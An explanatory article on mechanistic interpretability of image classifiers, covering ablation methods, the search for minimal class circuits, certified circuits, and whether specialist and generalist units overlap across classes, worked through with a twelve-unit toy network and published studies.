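# Specialist and Generalist Units in Classifiers: How Far the Circuits of Different Classes Overlap

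## Classifiers, units and circuits

A classifier is a neural network that gives each input one label, or class, from a fixed list. An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, chooses among 1,000 labels, such as "American alligator" and "revolver". The network computes its choice in layers. The first layer takes in pixel values, and each later layer takes in numbers from the layers before it. The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class's score or logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

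Layers consist of units. A unit is a single neuron or, in networks that scan an image with small filters, a single channel. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The logit of class c is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … plus a constant, where the h's are the outputs of the units in the second-to-last layer and the w's are the weights that link them to class c. A unit with a large positive weight raises the logit when it is active, and one with a weight of zero has no direct influence on it. Training rewards correct answers and doesn't reserve units for particular classes, so a unit may end up contributing to one logit or to all thousand.

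Whether a trained classifier keeps its working for different classes apart is therefore something one has to find out by looking inside.

### Nodes and edges

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network as a graph and a circuit as the part of that graph that supposedly drives some behaviour. A node is any internal part that can be switched off on its own, and an edge is a connection between two nodes. Suppose a unit that responds to wheels feeds two later units, one for cars and one for bicycles. Switching off the wheel unit removes its signal from both, whereas cutting only its edge to the bicycle unit doesn't affect the car unit.

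Researchers choose what counts as a node, and the choice greatly affects how many nodes a model has. Many recent image classifiers, and nearly all language models, are transformers, which alternate between attention heads (which move information between places in the image or text) and MLP blocks (which process each place separately and contain thousands of neurons). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five language models at two levels of detail. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were whole heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were single MLP neurons. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) divided a vision transformer into 74,160 nodes, using one node per head in some places and one per dimension in others.

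The definition of an edge also varies. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) define an edge as a single nonzero weight. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) define it as everything that one head or MLP block contributes to the input of another. They prefer edges to nodes in image classifiers because a unit with several functions can then belong to one circuit through some of its connections and to another through the rest.

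### Ablation

Ablating a node means overwriting its output while the network runs and observing the effect on the decision. Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute. For example, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit in the early image classifier AlexNet that responds to wheels. In a made-up case, such a unit outputs 4 on a certain photograph of a car, 0.1 on a photograph of a dog, and 0.5 on average over all images. On the car photograph, zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 0.5, and resampling replaces it with the unit's value on some other input, such as the 0.1 from the dog photograph.

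Zero ablation is the simplest of these methods and the most criticized. Hadad and colleagues repeat the usual complaint that zero is an arbitrary value, and that if the network never encountered it in training, it may fail because later layers receive unusual input, not because the unit's information is lost. A second difference matters more for comparing classes. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean ablation and resampling delete only what varies from input to input, whereas zero ablation also deletes what is constant. A unit that outputs 7 on every image still outputs 7 after mean ablation, but outputs 0 after zero ablation.

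Mean ablation also differs from resampling. It inserts the average value, whereas resampling, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it, tries many replacement values and averages their effects. If a unit outputs 0 on half of all images and 10 on the other half, the mean is 5, a value that no image produces. Gao and colleagues, who use mean ablation, acknowledge that it is a weaker test than substituting any value the node normally takes. They think this is acceptable because an unusual value should harm a circuit's performance much more often than it helps.

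Żukowska and colleagues use a variant of resampling for images. They cut the object out of the photograph, fill the hole with plausible background, run the network on the edited picture, and feed the resulting values to every connection outside the circuit. Because the background stays, parts that respond only to background make no difference and are left out of the circuit. This suits someone who wants to know how the network recognises the object, but it would miss the part of a boat detector that relied on water.

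### Sufficient and necessary

A set of nodes is sufficient for a decision if the decision survives ablating everything else. It is necessary if ablating the set, with everything else intact, destroys the decision. Neither property implies the other, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a node C that has two inputs, A and B. If either input alone switches C on, A is sufficient but not necessary. If C needs both, each input is necessary but neither is sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a formal version of the first case. When several parts each carry enough signal to settle the outcome, any one of them is sufficient, and removing any one does not change the outcome.

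Some circuits pass both tests. Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, then looked for the parts that determine whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Twelve nodes and nine edges perform the task almost perfectly when the rest of the model is mean-ablated. Across their set of tasks, deleting only the circuits badly damaged performance.

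"Sufficient" also has a looser use. Heimersheim and Nanda call a node sufficient if copying its value from a normal run into a run on a corrupted input restores the right answer. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which fetches the word "Nobel", and a later neuron, which combines it with "Peace". Copying the neuron's value alone restores the answer, because that value already includes the head's contribution. But if the head were ablated and only the neuron kept, the neuron would have no "Nobel" to combine with "Peace".

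A class circuit has to pass the stricter test. In Zhang's version it is a set of nodes that reproduces one yes-or-no decision of the full model, namely whether the model predicts class c for a given image, while every node outside the set sits at its average value. The circuit's answer is yes exactly when c's logit is still the largest. The standard is the full model's own decision, right or wrong. (Finding a small circuit of this kind takes a search, since nobody can try every combination of 74,160 nodes.)

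### Why compare the circuits of different classes

The circuit for a single class reveals little about how the network is organised. Li and Subramani point out that a part may matter for one task only because it matters for every task, which one can check by looking at the other tasks' circuits. The same applies to classes. If the circuits for alligators and revolvers have no parts in common, one can study, repair or change the network's handling of alligators separately from its handling of revolvers, but this becomes harder if the circuits share most of their parts.

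Researchers looked for this separation some years ago with cruder tools. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing a unit that responded to beds strongly affected the recognition of bedrooms and hotel rooms, but removing any single unit barely changed overall accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed units from a small classifier and found that some removals hurt several classes, while another hurt one class far more than the rest. Software engineers went further and tried to split classifiers into parts. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) divided a trained network into one yes-or-no module per class, with a small loss of accuracy, so that a developer could reuse a module elsewhere or swap it for another. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) outlines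 such a swap for a model that is weak on one class. A stronger model's module for that class runs alongside the weak model, and the module's output replaces the weak model's output for the class.

In a repair experiment on a single network, Zhang pruned a vision transformer by deleting 70% of its weights without retraining. Its accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring the deleted weights in the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. On a finer measure, the log-probability the model gives to the right class, this reversed 79% of the drop, compared with 28% for restoring weights from other classes' circuits. So the alligator circuit contains weights that matter particularly for recognizing alligators, though the repair was less complete than accuracy alone would make it seem.

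The more ambitious use of circuits is to edit a model's behaviour. Some image models are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written across a picture makes the model name that word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues looked for the circuit that carries the attack in OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, and weakened the attack's signal there. For large lettering, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. The defence also worked when the text ran around the picture's frame, but clean accuracy fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Shared parts between circuits could cause such side effects, though there are other possible causes. Li and Subramani raise the same worry about methods that correct a language model's facts by rewriting particular weight matrices. If many tasks use those matrices,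 the correction may affect those tasks too.

### A toy network

A network of twelve units, unlike a real classifier, is small enough to follow by hand, and it contains several of the situations that make class circuits hard to interpret.

The toy network sorts images into three equally frequent classes, A, B and C. Each unit outputs 1 when on and 0 when off.

- Unit g is on for every image and adds 2 to every score.
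- Unit a is on for A images and adds 1 to A's score.
- Units b1 and b2 are both on for B images, and each adds 1 to B's score.
- Units c1 to c8 are all on for C images, and each adds 1/6 to C's score.

The scores are then:

score of A = 2g + a

score of B = 2g + b1 + b2

score of C = 2g + (c1 + c2 + … + c8)/6

The network predicts a class when its score reaches 3. The example uses this threshold instead of picking the highest score because unit g raises all three scores equally. Removing g could never change which score is highest, but it can bring a score below 3. This is like adding a fourth option, "none of these", for inputs where no score reaches 3.

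On an A image, the intact network gives A a score of 3 and the other two classes 2 each, so it predicts A. It gives B a score of 4 on B images and C a score of 3⅓ on C images. The table shows the score of the correct class after zero ablation of one unit at a time.

| Unit removed | A image | B image | C image | Classes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | 3⅓ | none |
| g | 1 | 2 | 1⅓ | A, B and C |
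| a | 2 | 4 | 3⅓ | A |
| b1 or b2 | 3 | 3 | 3⅓ | none |
| any one of c1 to c8 | 3 | 4 | 3⅙ | none |

Removing g breaks every class, and overall accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Removing a breaks only A, so accuracy falls to two thirds. Ablating edges can be more selective, since cutting only g's connection to B's score would break B alone. The result for g also depends on the kind of ablation. Zero ablation shows how much the network depends on g, but mean ablation and resampling would change nothing, because g outputs 1 on every image and both would replace that 1 with another 1.

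In the last two rows, "breaks nothing" means that the score fell but stayed high enough to leave the decision unchanged. Removing b1 lowers B's score from 4 to 3, which is exactly the threshold. Removing one c unit lowers C's score by a sixth, which is half its margin above the threshold. Ranking units by how much their removal damages decisions would therefore identify g and a but miss the other ten, even though those ten are the only units that respond differently to B and C images than to anything else.

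In a working model, too, a group of neurons can be necessary even though no single member is. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They ablated nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then removed members of the group and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. Their measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. Not every group is redundant in this way. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

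## The minimal circuit of one class

Removing units one at a time identified only g and a in the toy network, because the other ten can compensate for one another. To find a class circuit, one ablates many units together and checks whether the rest still produce the decision. For class B, g and either b1 or b2 are enough, since on a B image they give a score of 2 + 1 = 3, which reaches the threshold. Both units in the pair are needed, because g alone gives 2 and a single b unit gives 1.

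Class A has only one such circuit, which consists of g and a. For class C, g supplies 2 and six c units supply the remaining 1. Any six of the eight c units will work, so C has 28 such circuits of seven units each.

### Minimal and minimum circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a sufficient circuit minimal if no smaller set of its own neurons is also sufficient. A minimum circuit is the smallest sufficient circuit anywhere in the network. Every minimum circuit is minimal, but a minimal circuit can be much larger than the minimum. If the toy network had one more unit, d, which is on for C images and adds 1 to C's score, then g and d would form a sufficient circuit of two units. The old circuits of seven units would still be minimal, because dropping a c unit from one of them leaves a score of only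 2⅚. A search that ablated d early would end with seven units, and nothing in its result would show that two were enough.

Hadad and colleagues show that checking whether a circuit is minimal by dropping each node in turn, to see if the decision changes, can fail. Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its nodes output 1. Node v1 copies x₂, while v2 and v3 copy x₁. Nodes v4 and v5 output 1 when the inputs differ, and v6 always outputs 0. Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the whole network outputs x₂.

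The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 also outputs x₂, and removing any one of the three nodes breaks it. Without v2, for example, nothing cancels v3. But removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which outputs x₂ on its own and is therefore the minimum circuit. Hadad and colleagues call the three-node circuit locally minimal because no single node can be removed. It is not minimal in the strict sense, which requires that no smaller subset of its nodes be sufficient. The pair v2 and v4 is strictly minimal, because the two nodes output x₂ together and neither does so alone, but it is twice the size of the minimum circuit.

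This problem cannot arise if adding nodes to a sufficient circuit always leaves it sufficient, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Suppose the circuit contained a smaller sufficient set. Adding back all but one of the missing nodes would keep that set sufficient, so the one-at-a-time check would have shown that the last node could be removed. The toy network is monotonic because none of its units lowers a score. A real classifier has negative weights, so monotonicity is not guaranteed.

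### How hard the search is

Adolfi and colleagues study the problem of finding, for a given network, input and number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input, or reporting that none exists. They prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

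Finding a minimal circuit is hard because there are so many combinations of units. One can see this by turning a standard hard problem, deciding whether a group of people contains k who all know each other, into a search for a circuit. The network has an input unit that switches on one unit per person, and a unit for each pair of acquaintances that switches on only if both people's units are on. The output unit switches on if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units are on, which is the number of pairs among k people. For k = 3, a circuit of eight units (the input, the output, three people and three pairs) can switch on the output only if those three people all know each other. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also quickly find groups of mutual acquaintances.

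That network has only four layers, and Adolfi and colleagues find that keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty in general. They also rule out several kinds of approximation, including methods that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum size. These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, the plainest kind of network. The problem might be easier for trained classifiers, but nobody can assume so in advance.

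Adolfi and colleagues propose the quasi-minimal circuit as a substitute that is quick to compute. It is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal destroys sufficiency, but it may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. The search algorithm puts the nodes in some order and ablates the first half. If the decision survives, the algorithm also ablates half of the remainder; if the decision breaks, it restores half of what was ablated. It repeats these steps until it finds a point in the order where ablating one more node breaks the decision. Each test halves the range, so the 74,160 nodes of Zhang's vision transformer would need about 17 tests.

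The result depends heavily on the order in which the search removes units. For class A of the toy network, starting with the c and b units leads to the circuit of a and g. Starting with g breaks the decision immediately, so the search returns all twelve units, with g as the breaking point. This is a valid quasi-minimal circuit, but it is useless for comparing classes because its ten superfluous units would look like parts that A shares with B and C.

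Hadad and colleagues bound the minimum from below by looking for blocking sets, which are sets of nodes whose ablation breaks the decision no matter which other nodes stay. A sufficient circuit has to include at least one member of every blocking set. If the test is monotonic, the smallest set that does so is a minimum circuit. For class C of the toy network, g is a blocking set, and so is every trio of c units. A sufficient circuit must therefore contain g and can leave out at most two c units, so it has at least six of them. On small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three nodes, which gave them a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit. Some circuits found by a simpler search were exactly that size, so they were minimum. For larger models, researchers use faster searches that don't prove a circuit is minimum.

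### Scoring nodes and edges

The search that needs the least compute scores every node or edge, keeps the highest-scoring ones and ablates the rest. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists *Pruning for feature-preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) among earlier works that select circuits by score.

A common score multiplies a node's activation by a gradient, which is the rate at which the class's logit changes as the node's output changes. Zhang uses a version of it to pick out the units that matter most for a class. The score of unit u for class c is

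|∂z_c/∂h_u · (h_u − h̄_u)|

where z_c is the logit of class c, h_u is the unit's output on an image and h̄_u is its mean output. The product estimates how far the logit would move if mean ablation replaced h_u with h̄_u. To estimate the effect of zero ablation, one puts zero in place of the mean, which leaves activation times gradient.

The procedure starts by running the network on images of the class. One backward pass per image gives the gradients for every node, so scoring takes little compute. The procedure then averages each node's scores over the images and keeps the top fraction of nodes. Anani and colleagues make this selection separately within each layer, so every layer keeps some nodes. For a language model, they score edges instead and keep the top fraction of those.

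In the toy network, the zero-ablation version of the score on C images is 2 for g, ⅙ for each c unit and 0 for every other unit. This ranking correctly separates the units that matter for C from those that don't, but it can't show that six c units are enough. On B images, b1 and b2 both score 1, so a cutoff either keeps both, when B needs only one, or chooses between them arbitrarily. Each score estimates the effect of removing one node while all the others stay, but a circuit search removes most of the nodes. The estimate can also be wrong for a single node, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and ablation may be a large change.

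### Testing and removing

A slower search replaces the estimate with a test. It starts from the full network and goes through the edges or nodes in a fixed order, often from the output back towards the input. It ablates each edge in turn, for instance by resampling, also known as activation patching. If the network's output stays within a set tolerance, the edge remains ablated for the rest of the search. Otherwise the search restores it before moving on. The edges still intact at the end form the circuit. Anani and colleagues cite ACDC as a method that automates this kind of pruning in language models.

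For class C of the toy network under zero ablation, the search can test the units in the order g, a, b1, b2, c1 to c8. Ablating g lowers the score to 1⅓, so the search restores g. Removing a, b1 and b2 has no effect, so they stay ablated. Removing c1 lowers the score to 3⅙ and then removing c2 lowers it to exactly 3, so these stay ablated too. Also removing c3 would lower the score to 2⅚, so the search keeps c3 and, for the same reason, c4 to c8. The resulting circuit is g and c3 to c8. Testing the c units in reverse order would have given g and c1 to c6, which is just as good.

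One pass needs one test per node, and Hadad and colleagues prove that it yields a minimal circuit if the test is monotonic. If the test is not monotonic, a node that was necessary early in the pass may become unnecessary later, so the search has to repeat until a whole pass removes nothing. The number of tests can then grow with the square of the number of nodes. For 74,160 nodes, that is on the order of 5.5 billion tests, and the result is still only locally minimal.

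The tests are also limited to the images someone chose. Hadad and colleagues ran the one-pass search on four small image classifiers, then used verification software to check whether the circuits stayed within tolerance for every slight alteration of the images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset. When they ran the same software at every step of the search, all the circuits stayed within tolerance. The circuits for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, grew from an average of 12.6 neurons to 15.8, and finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

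### Learning a mask

The third kind of search considers all nodes at once. Zhang gives each of the N nodes a number mᵢ, called its mask logit, and keeps the node if mᵢ is positive. Otherwise the node sits at its mean. Training adjusts the mask logits, while the weights of the classifier stay fixed, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(m) = E_x CE(z^m(x), y(x)) + λ Σᵢ σ(mᵢ)

The first term measures how badly the circuit reproduces the full model's decision. For an image x, y(x) is 1 if the full model predicts class c and 0 if it doesn't. The pair z^m(x) contains the masked model's logits for class c and its strongest competitor, which determine the circuit's answer. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong or unsure answers. If the logit for c is 2 higher than its competitor's, the penalty is 0.13 when the full model also predicts c and 2.13 when it doesn't. E_x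 is the average over training images, half of which show class c.

The second term penalizes circuit size. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so the sum smoothly approximates the number of nodes kept. Zhang limits mask logits to between −1 and 1, where σ runs from 0.27 to 0.73. With the weight λ set to 0.00004, moving the logits of a thousand nodes from 1 to −1 reduces the penalty by about 0.018. Dropping those nodes therefore lowers the total loss if cross-entropy rises by less than that.

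Each node is either in the circuit or out of it, and this binary choice gives training no gradient to follow. Zhang therefore applies a binary mask when running the network, but computes gradients for the update as if the mask were a smooth function. All nodes start in the circuit, and those with positive mask logits after 45 passes over the images make up the final circuit.

Unlike scoring, this search can account for how nodes work together, and it doesn't need to test each node separately. The circuits it finds are small but have not been shown to be minimal. On 20 classes, raising λ from 0.00002 to 0.00008 reduced the circuits' average density from 20.6% to 7.5%, after they were trimmed to match the fidelity of other models' circuits. Lower fidelity explains only part of this reduction. Zhang compared circuits trained at the highest λ with circuits trained at the middle λ and then trimmed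 to the same fidelity. Those trained at the highest λ needed 7.3 percentage points fewer of the network's nodes, so the trimmed circuits were well above the minimum size.

### How the set-up changes the answer

A mask can be trained to reproduce either the correct labels or the model's own decisions. Training on the correct labels may find a combination of nodes that solves the task in a way the model doesn't. Zhang demonstrated this by training masks on a false rule that assigned the images of one class to the logit of an unrelated one. The resulting circuits used 19% of the nodes and followed the rule on 92.9% of new images, though the full model doesn't follow it. With randomly shuffled labels, which follow no rule, accuracy stayed near chance at 52.5%. A circuit's ability to produce the right answers is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Training on the model's decisions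 removes the reward for correcting its mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit reaches those decisions the way the model does.

**Nodes or edges.** In the toy network, the circuits for A and B share the node g but no edges. A needs the connections from g and a to A's score, and B needs those from g and one b unit to B's score. Counting either nodes or edges is correct, but the choice affects both overlap and size. Zhang found that circuits in a vision transformer with 70% of its weights pruned contained about a third as many weights as the original model's circuits, but slightly more nodes. Most of the apparent simplification came from pruning, which had removed weights throughout the model.

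**The type of ablation.** Mean ablation changes the toy network's circuits considerably. No circuit needs g any more, because mean ablation leaves g's constant output in place. Each of the other units is on for a third of all images, so its mean is ⅓, and an ablated c unit still contributes a third of its usual amount. With five c units kept and three ablated, C's score is 2 + (5 + 3 × ⅓)/6 = 3, which is just enough. With four kept, it is 2 8/9, which is too low.

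| Class | Minimal circuits under zero ablation | Minimal circuits under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| A | g with a | a |
| B | g with b1, or g with b2 | b1, or b2 |
| C | g with any six c units (28 choices) | any five c units (56 choices) |

The circuits of all three classes share g under zero ablation but share nothing under mean ablation. Whether they overlap therefore depends on whether a constant signal should count as part of a decision.

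The choice of ablation doesn't always matter so much in real networks. Hadad and colleagues found circuits of nearly the same size with zero and mean ablation (20.0 and 19.2 neurons on MNIST, for instance). Resampling made more of a difference in Zhang's vision transformer, where circuits on 20 classes held 19.8% of the nodes, compared with about 15% under mean ablation. This fits Gao and colleagues' earlier point that mean ablation is the easier test.

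Transformers have a step called LayerNorm that divides the values at each place in the image by their spread. Suppose ablation reduces the spread from 4 to 2. LayerNorm then divides by 2, so every surviving value comes out twice as large. This can let a few nodes have the effect of many, but only because the others have been removed. When Zhang fixed LayerNorm at the full model's spread, the accuracy of circuits trained on labels fell by 22.6 points.

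Holding the spread constant during training caused a different problem. Mean values sometimes made the actual spread much larger than normal, so dividing by the normal spread produced enormous numbers, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang's solution, the LayerNorm clamp, divides by the current spread or the full model's, whichever is larger. This prevents amplification but still allows LayerNorm to shrink unusually large values. Because the clamp needs the full model's spread, the circuits couldn't run as separate networks.

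**Matched fidelity.** A circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to be wrong more often, so a comparison of sizes means little unless the circuits reproduce their models equally well. Zhang measures fidelity with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which circuit and model agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the model's output is yes for 20 images out of 100, a circuit whose output is always no agrees with it on 80. Both p_o and p_e are then 0.8, so κ is 0.

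To compare several models' circuits for one class, Zhang sets a common target equal to the lowest κ among them. He then ranks each circuit's nodes by mask logit and trims the circuit to the smallest size that still meets the target. For American alligators, this reduced the original model's circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%, and its κ from 0.72 to 0.68. Because each class has its own target, the sizes of two models' alligator circuits can be compared directly, but an alligator circuit and a revolver circuit from the same model may have had to meet different targets.

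### Certified circuits

The circuit found also depends on the images used in the search. If most of the crocodile photographs also contain a bird, the search may put a bird detector in the crocodile circuit. Anani and colleagues address this by repeating the search on many random subsets of the images. In their vision experiments, they drew 1,000 subsets, leaving out each image with a probability of 60%, and ran an ordinary scoring search on each. A node enters the certified circuit only if more than 95% of such searches would select it, after allowing for sampling error.

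The method comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, a certified decision to include or exclude a node remains the same after up to r changes to the image set, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image. The formula is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

where τ is the required share of votes, p_del is the probability of leaving out an image, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 0.95 and 0.6, the result is 1. The proven protection in the main vision experiments thus covers a change to a single image. Leaving out 99% of the images would raise r to 59, but each search would then see about one image in a hundred, which only a large collection can support.

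The practical gains are larger than that guarantee suggests. Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, by setting all channels outside the circuit to zero. Ordinary circuits reached their best average accuracy, 83%, at a density of 70%, while certified circuits reached 95% at a density of 34%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the full model classifies correctly only 7% of the time, the best accuracy was 60% for ordinary circuits and 94% for certified ones. For the class "digital watch", the certified circuit kept channels that respond to watch faces and dials, and left out many that respond to hands and wrists.

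These accuracies were measured only on images of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that always predicted "digital watch" would score 100% on the digital watch images. The full ResNet-101 classifies 78% of the ImageNet images correctly, so a circuit that classifies 95% correctly must disagree with the model on at least 17% of them. This disagreement lowers the circuit's fidelity. The results show that certification finds smaller sets of channels that favour the class more reliably, but not that these sets reproduce the model's decisions more closely.

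Voting could also remove too much. Suppose a search on the toy network picked b1 for half of the subsets and b2 for the other half. Neither node would reach 95%, so B's certified circuit would contain only g, which is insufficient. Anani and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that this didn't happen on a damaging scale with their scoring searches, which can keep both nodes when two are equally useful.

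Anani and colleagues also varied the density of the circuits and measured their accuracy on images. Very small circuits had low accuracy because they lacked channels that the class needs. As the circuits grew, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to channels that carry misleading features or evidence for other classes. On a photograph of a watch on a wrist, for example, a circuit without the channels for other objects is unlikely to name anything but the watch. Restoring those channels makes other answers more likely, and at full density the accuracy is the full model's 78%. Certified circuits follow the same pattern, but their accuracy peaks higher and at a smaller size.

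The falling part of the curve shows that adding nodes can break a correct answer, so a search for a minimal circuit that judges circuits by their accuracy can't rely on monotonicity. One pass of testing and removing nodes may therefore leave superfluous ones behind. Even a circuit that fails when any single node is removed may contain a much smaller circuit that works.

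## Specialist and generalist units

Once a search has found a circuit for every class, one can count how many of them contain a given unit. A unit in the circuits of one or a few classes is a specialist, and a unit in the circuits of most classes is a generalist. Researchers called units "specialized" long before anyone computed class circuits, but they usually meant that a unit responds mainly to one class, or that removing it mainly harms performance on one class. A unit can be specialized in one of these senses and not in the others, and a dispute from 2018 to 2020 depended largely on this difference.

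### Responses, damage and membership

Selectivity describes when a unit is active. The usual measure, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience, compares a unit's mean output on its favourite class, μ_max, with its mean output on all other classes, μ_rest:

SI(u) = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. It is a poor measure of how many classes the unit responds to. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to two of them and to nothing else scores 0.998, almost the same score as a unit that responds to only one.

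Entropy separates these cases better. If P_u(c) is the share of the unit's total response that falls on class c, then

H(u) = −Σ_c P_u(c) log P_u(c)

The entropy of a unit's responses across classes is 0 if it responds to only one class, 0.69 if it responds equally to two, and 6.91 if it responds equally to a thousand. Researchers measure these responses differently. Zhang uses the strength of the unit's output. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, use the fraction of a class's recordings on which a neuron in an audio model outputs a value above zero. By their measure, a neuron that outputs 0.01 on every dog recording and 10 on every siren recording responds equally to both classes.

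The causal effect of a unit is what changes when one removes it. For each class c, this is the drop in accuracy on that class's images:

Δ(u, c) = accuracy on c with u − accuracy on c without u

The largest of these drops measures the worst damage to any single class. If every class has the same number of test images, their average equals the loss in overall accuracy.

The participation count is the number of class circuits that contain the unit:

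n(u) = Σ_c [u ∈ C_c]

Here C_c is the circuit for class c, and the bracket equals 1 if u belongs to it and 0 if not. The count is the number of circuits that contain u, whereas an overlap measure compares two whole circuits.

### Where the measures disagree

The table applies these measures to the toy network, using zero ablation and one minimal circuit per class.

| Unit | Selectivity index | Entropy | Largest drop in class accuracy | Participation count |
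|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 1.10 | 100 points (every class) | 3 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 100 points (A only) | 1 |
| b1 or b2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| any one of c1 to c8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

Unit b1 is perfectly selective, but removing it changes no decision, because b2 keeps B's score at the threshold. The two units are identical, yet whichever one the search keeps gets a participation count of 1 and the other gets 0. Similarly, each c unit belongs to only 21 of the 28 minimal circuits for C, so a search can leave it out. A unit with a count of 0 in one set of circuits may therefore still have a role.

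Unit g has a selectivity index of 0, the same value Morcos and colleagues assign to a unit that never fires, but all three classes depend on it under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, its participation count would be 0.

The toy network needs a small extension to include a unit that suppresses a class. Suppose unit a also comes on by mistake for some B images, where it raises A's score to 3. A new unit, s, is on for all B and C images and subtracts 1 from A's score, which prevents the false alarm. Judging by its responses, s is a unit for B and C, with a selectivity index of ⅓ and an entropy of 0.69. Yet s affects only A's score, and only A's circuit needs it. Removing s does no harm on A images, but it makes the network label some B images both A and B. A search that tested A's circuit on A images alone would leave s out, because those images produce no false alarms for it to prevent.

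Zhang has a score that catches such units, called discriminability:

D(u) = max(q_u, 1 − q_u)

where q_u is the probability that a random image of class c activates the unit more strongly than a random image of another class. For unit s and class A, q_u is 0, because s is always less active on A images. Its discriminability is therefore 1, the maximum. A unit that carries no information about the class scores 0.5.

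### The dispute over selective units

Many early attempts to explain neural networks relied on finding the images that most strongly activate single units. Morcos and colleagues tested whether units with such clear preferences are also important to the network's performance. They used an MLP trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They computed each unit's selectivity index, set its output to zero and measured the effect on the network's test loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers.

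On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selectivity predicted almost nothing. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, which means that the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also gives a unit credit for knowing a little about many classes. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers. (They chose zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks, so mean ablation isn't always the gentler method.)

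But test loss is an average over all classes. In a network with 365 classes, removing a unit could reduce accuracy on one class to zero and still lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Zhou and colleagues made this objection later in 2018, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. The bed unit mentioned earlier came from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

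Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding that removing selective units lowers overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but they found that it lowers accuracy more for the class it affects most.

The largest of 365 drops will be large partly by chance, so the comparison needs a control. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's representation, which gave them as many new directions as there were units, each a mixture of many units. Removing one of these directions did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing a real unit did. This is good evidence that the specialization isn't just a result of picking the largest drop. Predicting the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity is harder. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity of units in three copies of the network picked the right class for 38% of units in two other copies, which is far above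 chance.

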